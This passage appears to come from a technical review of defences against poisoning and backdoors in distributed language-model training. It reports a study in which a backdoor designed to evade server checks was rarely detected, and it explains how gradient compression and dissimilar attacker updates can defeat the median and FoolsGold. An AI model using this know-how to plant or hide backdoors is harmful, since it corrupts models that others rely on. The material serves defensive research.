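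*Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined training spread across distant sites, where each participant trains a full model. The server tested each submitted model on ordinary tasks and checked its answers to harmful requests. These checks were effective against simple attacks, but they detected a backdoor designed to evade them only 7 per cent of the time. The backdoor succeeded 80 per cent of the time without reducing ordinary performance. The study did not test Gauntlet, but Gauntlet's test of average loss is closer to the check on ordinary tasks than to the check on harmful requests, so this is the most direct evidence that such a test can miss a backdoor.

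### Which earlier defences developers have tried at this scale

These language-model experiments use only a few defences from research on small models, mostly against attacks the defences were not designed for.

| Defence | Largest language model | What the evidence covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Limiting or equalising the length of updates | 72 billion parameters | use in open runs, without a published poisoning experiment |
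| Lasting scores for each contributor | 72 billion | use in open runs, and simulations of a peer with extra data and one that fell behind |
| Comparison with a running average | 4 billion | attacks on signals between pipeline stages |
| Krum and Bulyan | 0.6 billion | attacks on signals between stages, with SENTINEL also running |

Lidin and colleagues (2025) say that equalising lengths greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious peers in practice, but they give no figures. The test of Krum and Bulyan shows mainly that these rules can run alongside SENTINEL without seriously slowing learning. The attackers corrupted what passed between stages, not the parameter gradients that Krum and Bulyan combine. Three of the eight workers at each stage were also malicious, whereas with eight contributors the original Krum is guaranteed to withstand only two attackers and Bulyan only one.

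None of these papers reports a test of the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FoolsGold, FLTrust or FLAME on a model with billions of parameters. Lidin and colleagues avoided the more sophisticated rules because many add a lot of computation or slow down learning. With 24 peers, there are only 276 pairs to compare, so the number of contributors is not the problem.

Compression is a more basic obstacle. Each Covenant-72B peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.6 per cent. If 17 peers chose these values independently, each parameter would receive values from about 0.27 peers on average, and its coordinate-wise median would be zero unless at least nine peers sent a value for it. Honest peers' choices probably overlap somewhat, but the median would still discard most of what they learned. FoolsGold could miss two attackers who changed different parameters, because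 their updates would have a cosine similarity of zero even if both attackers had the same goal.
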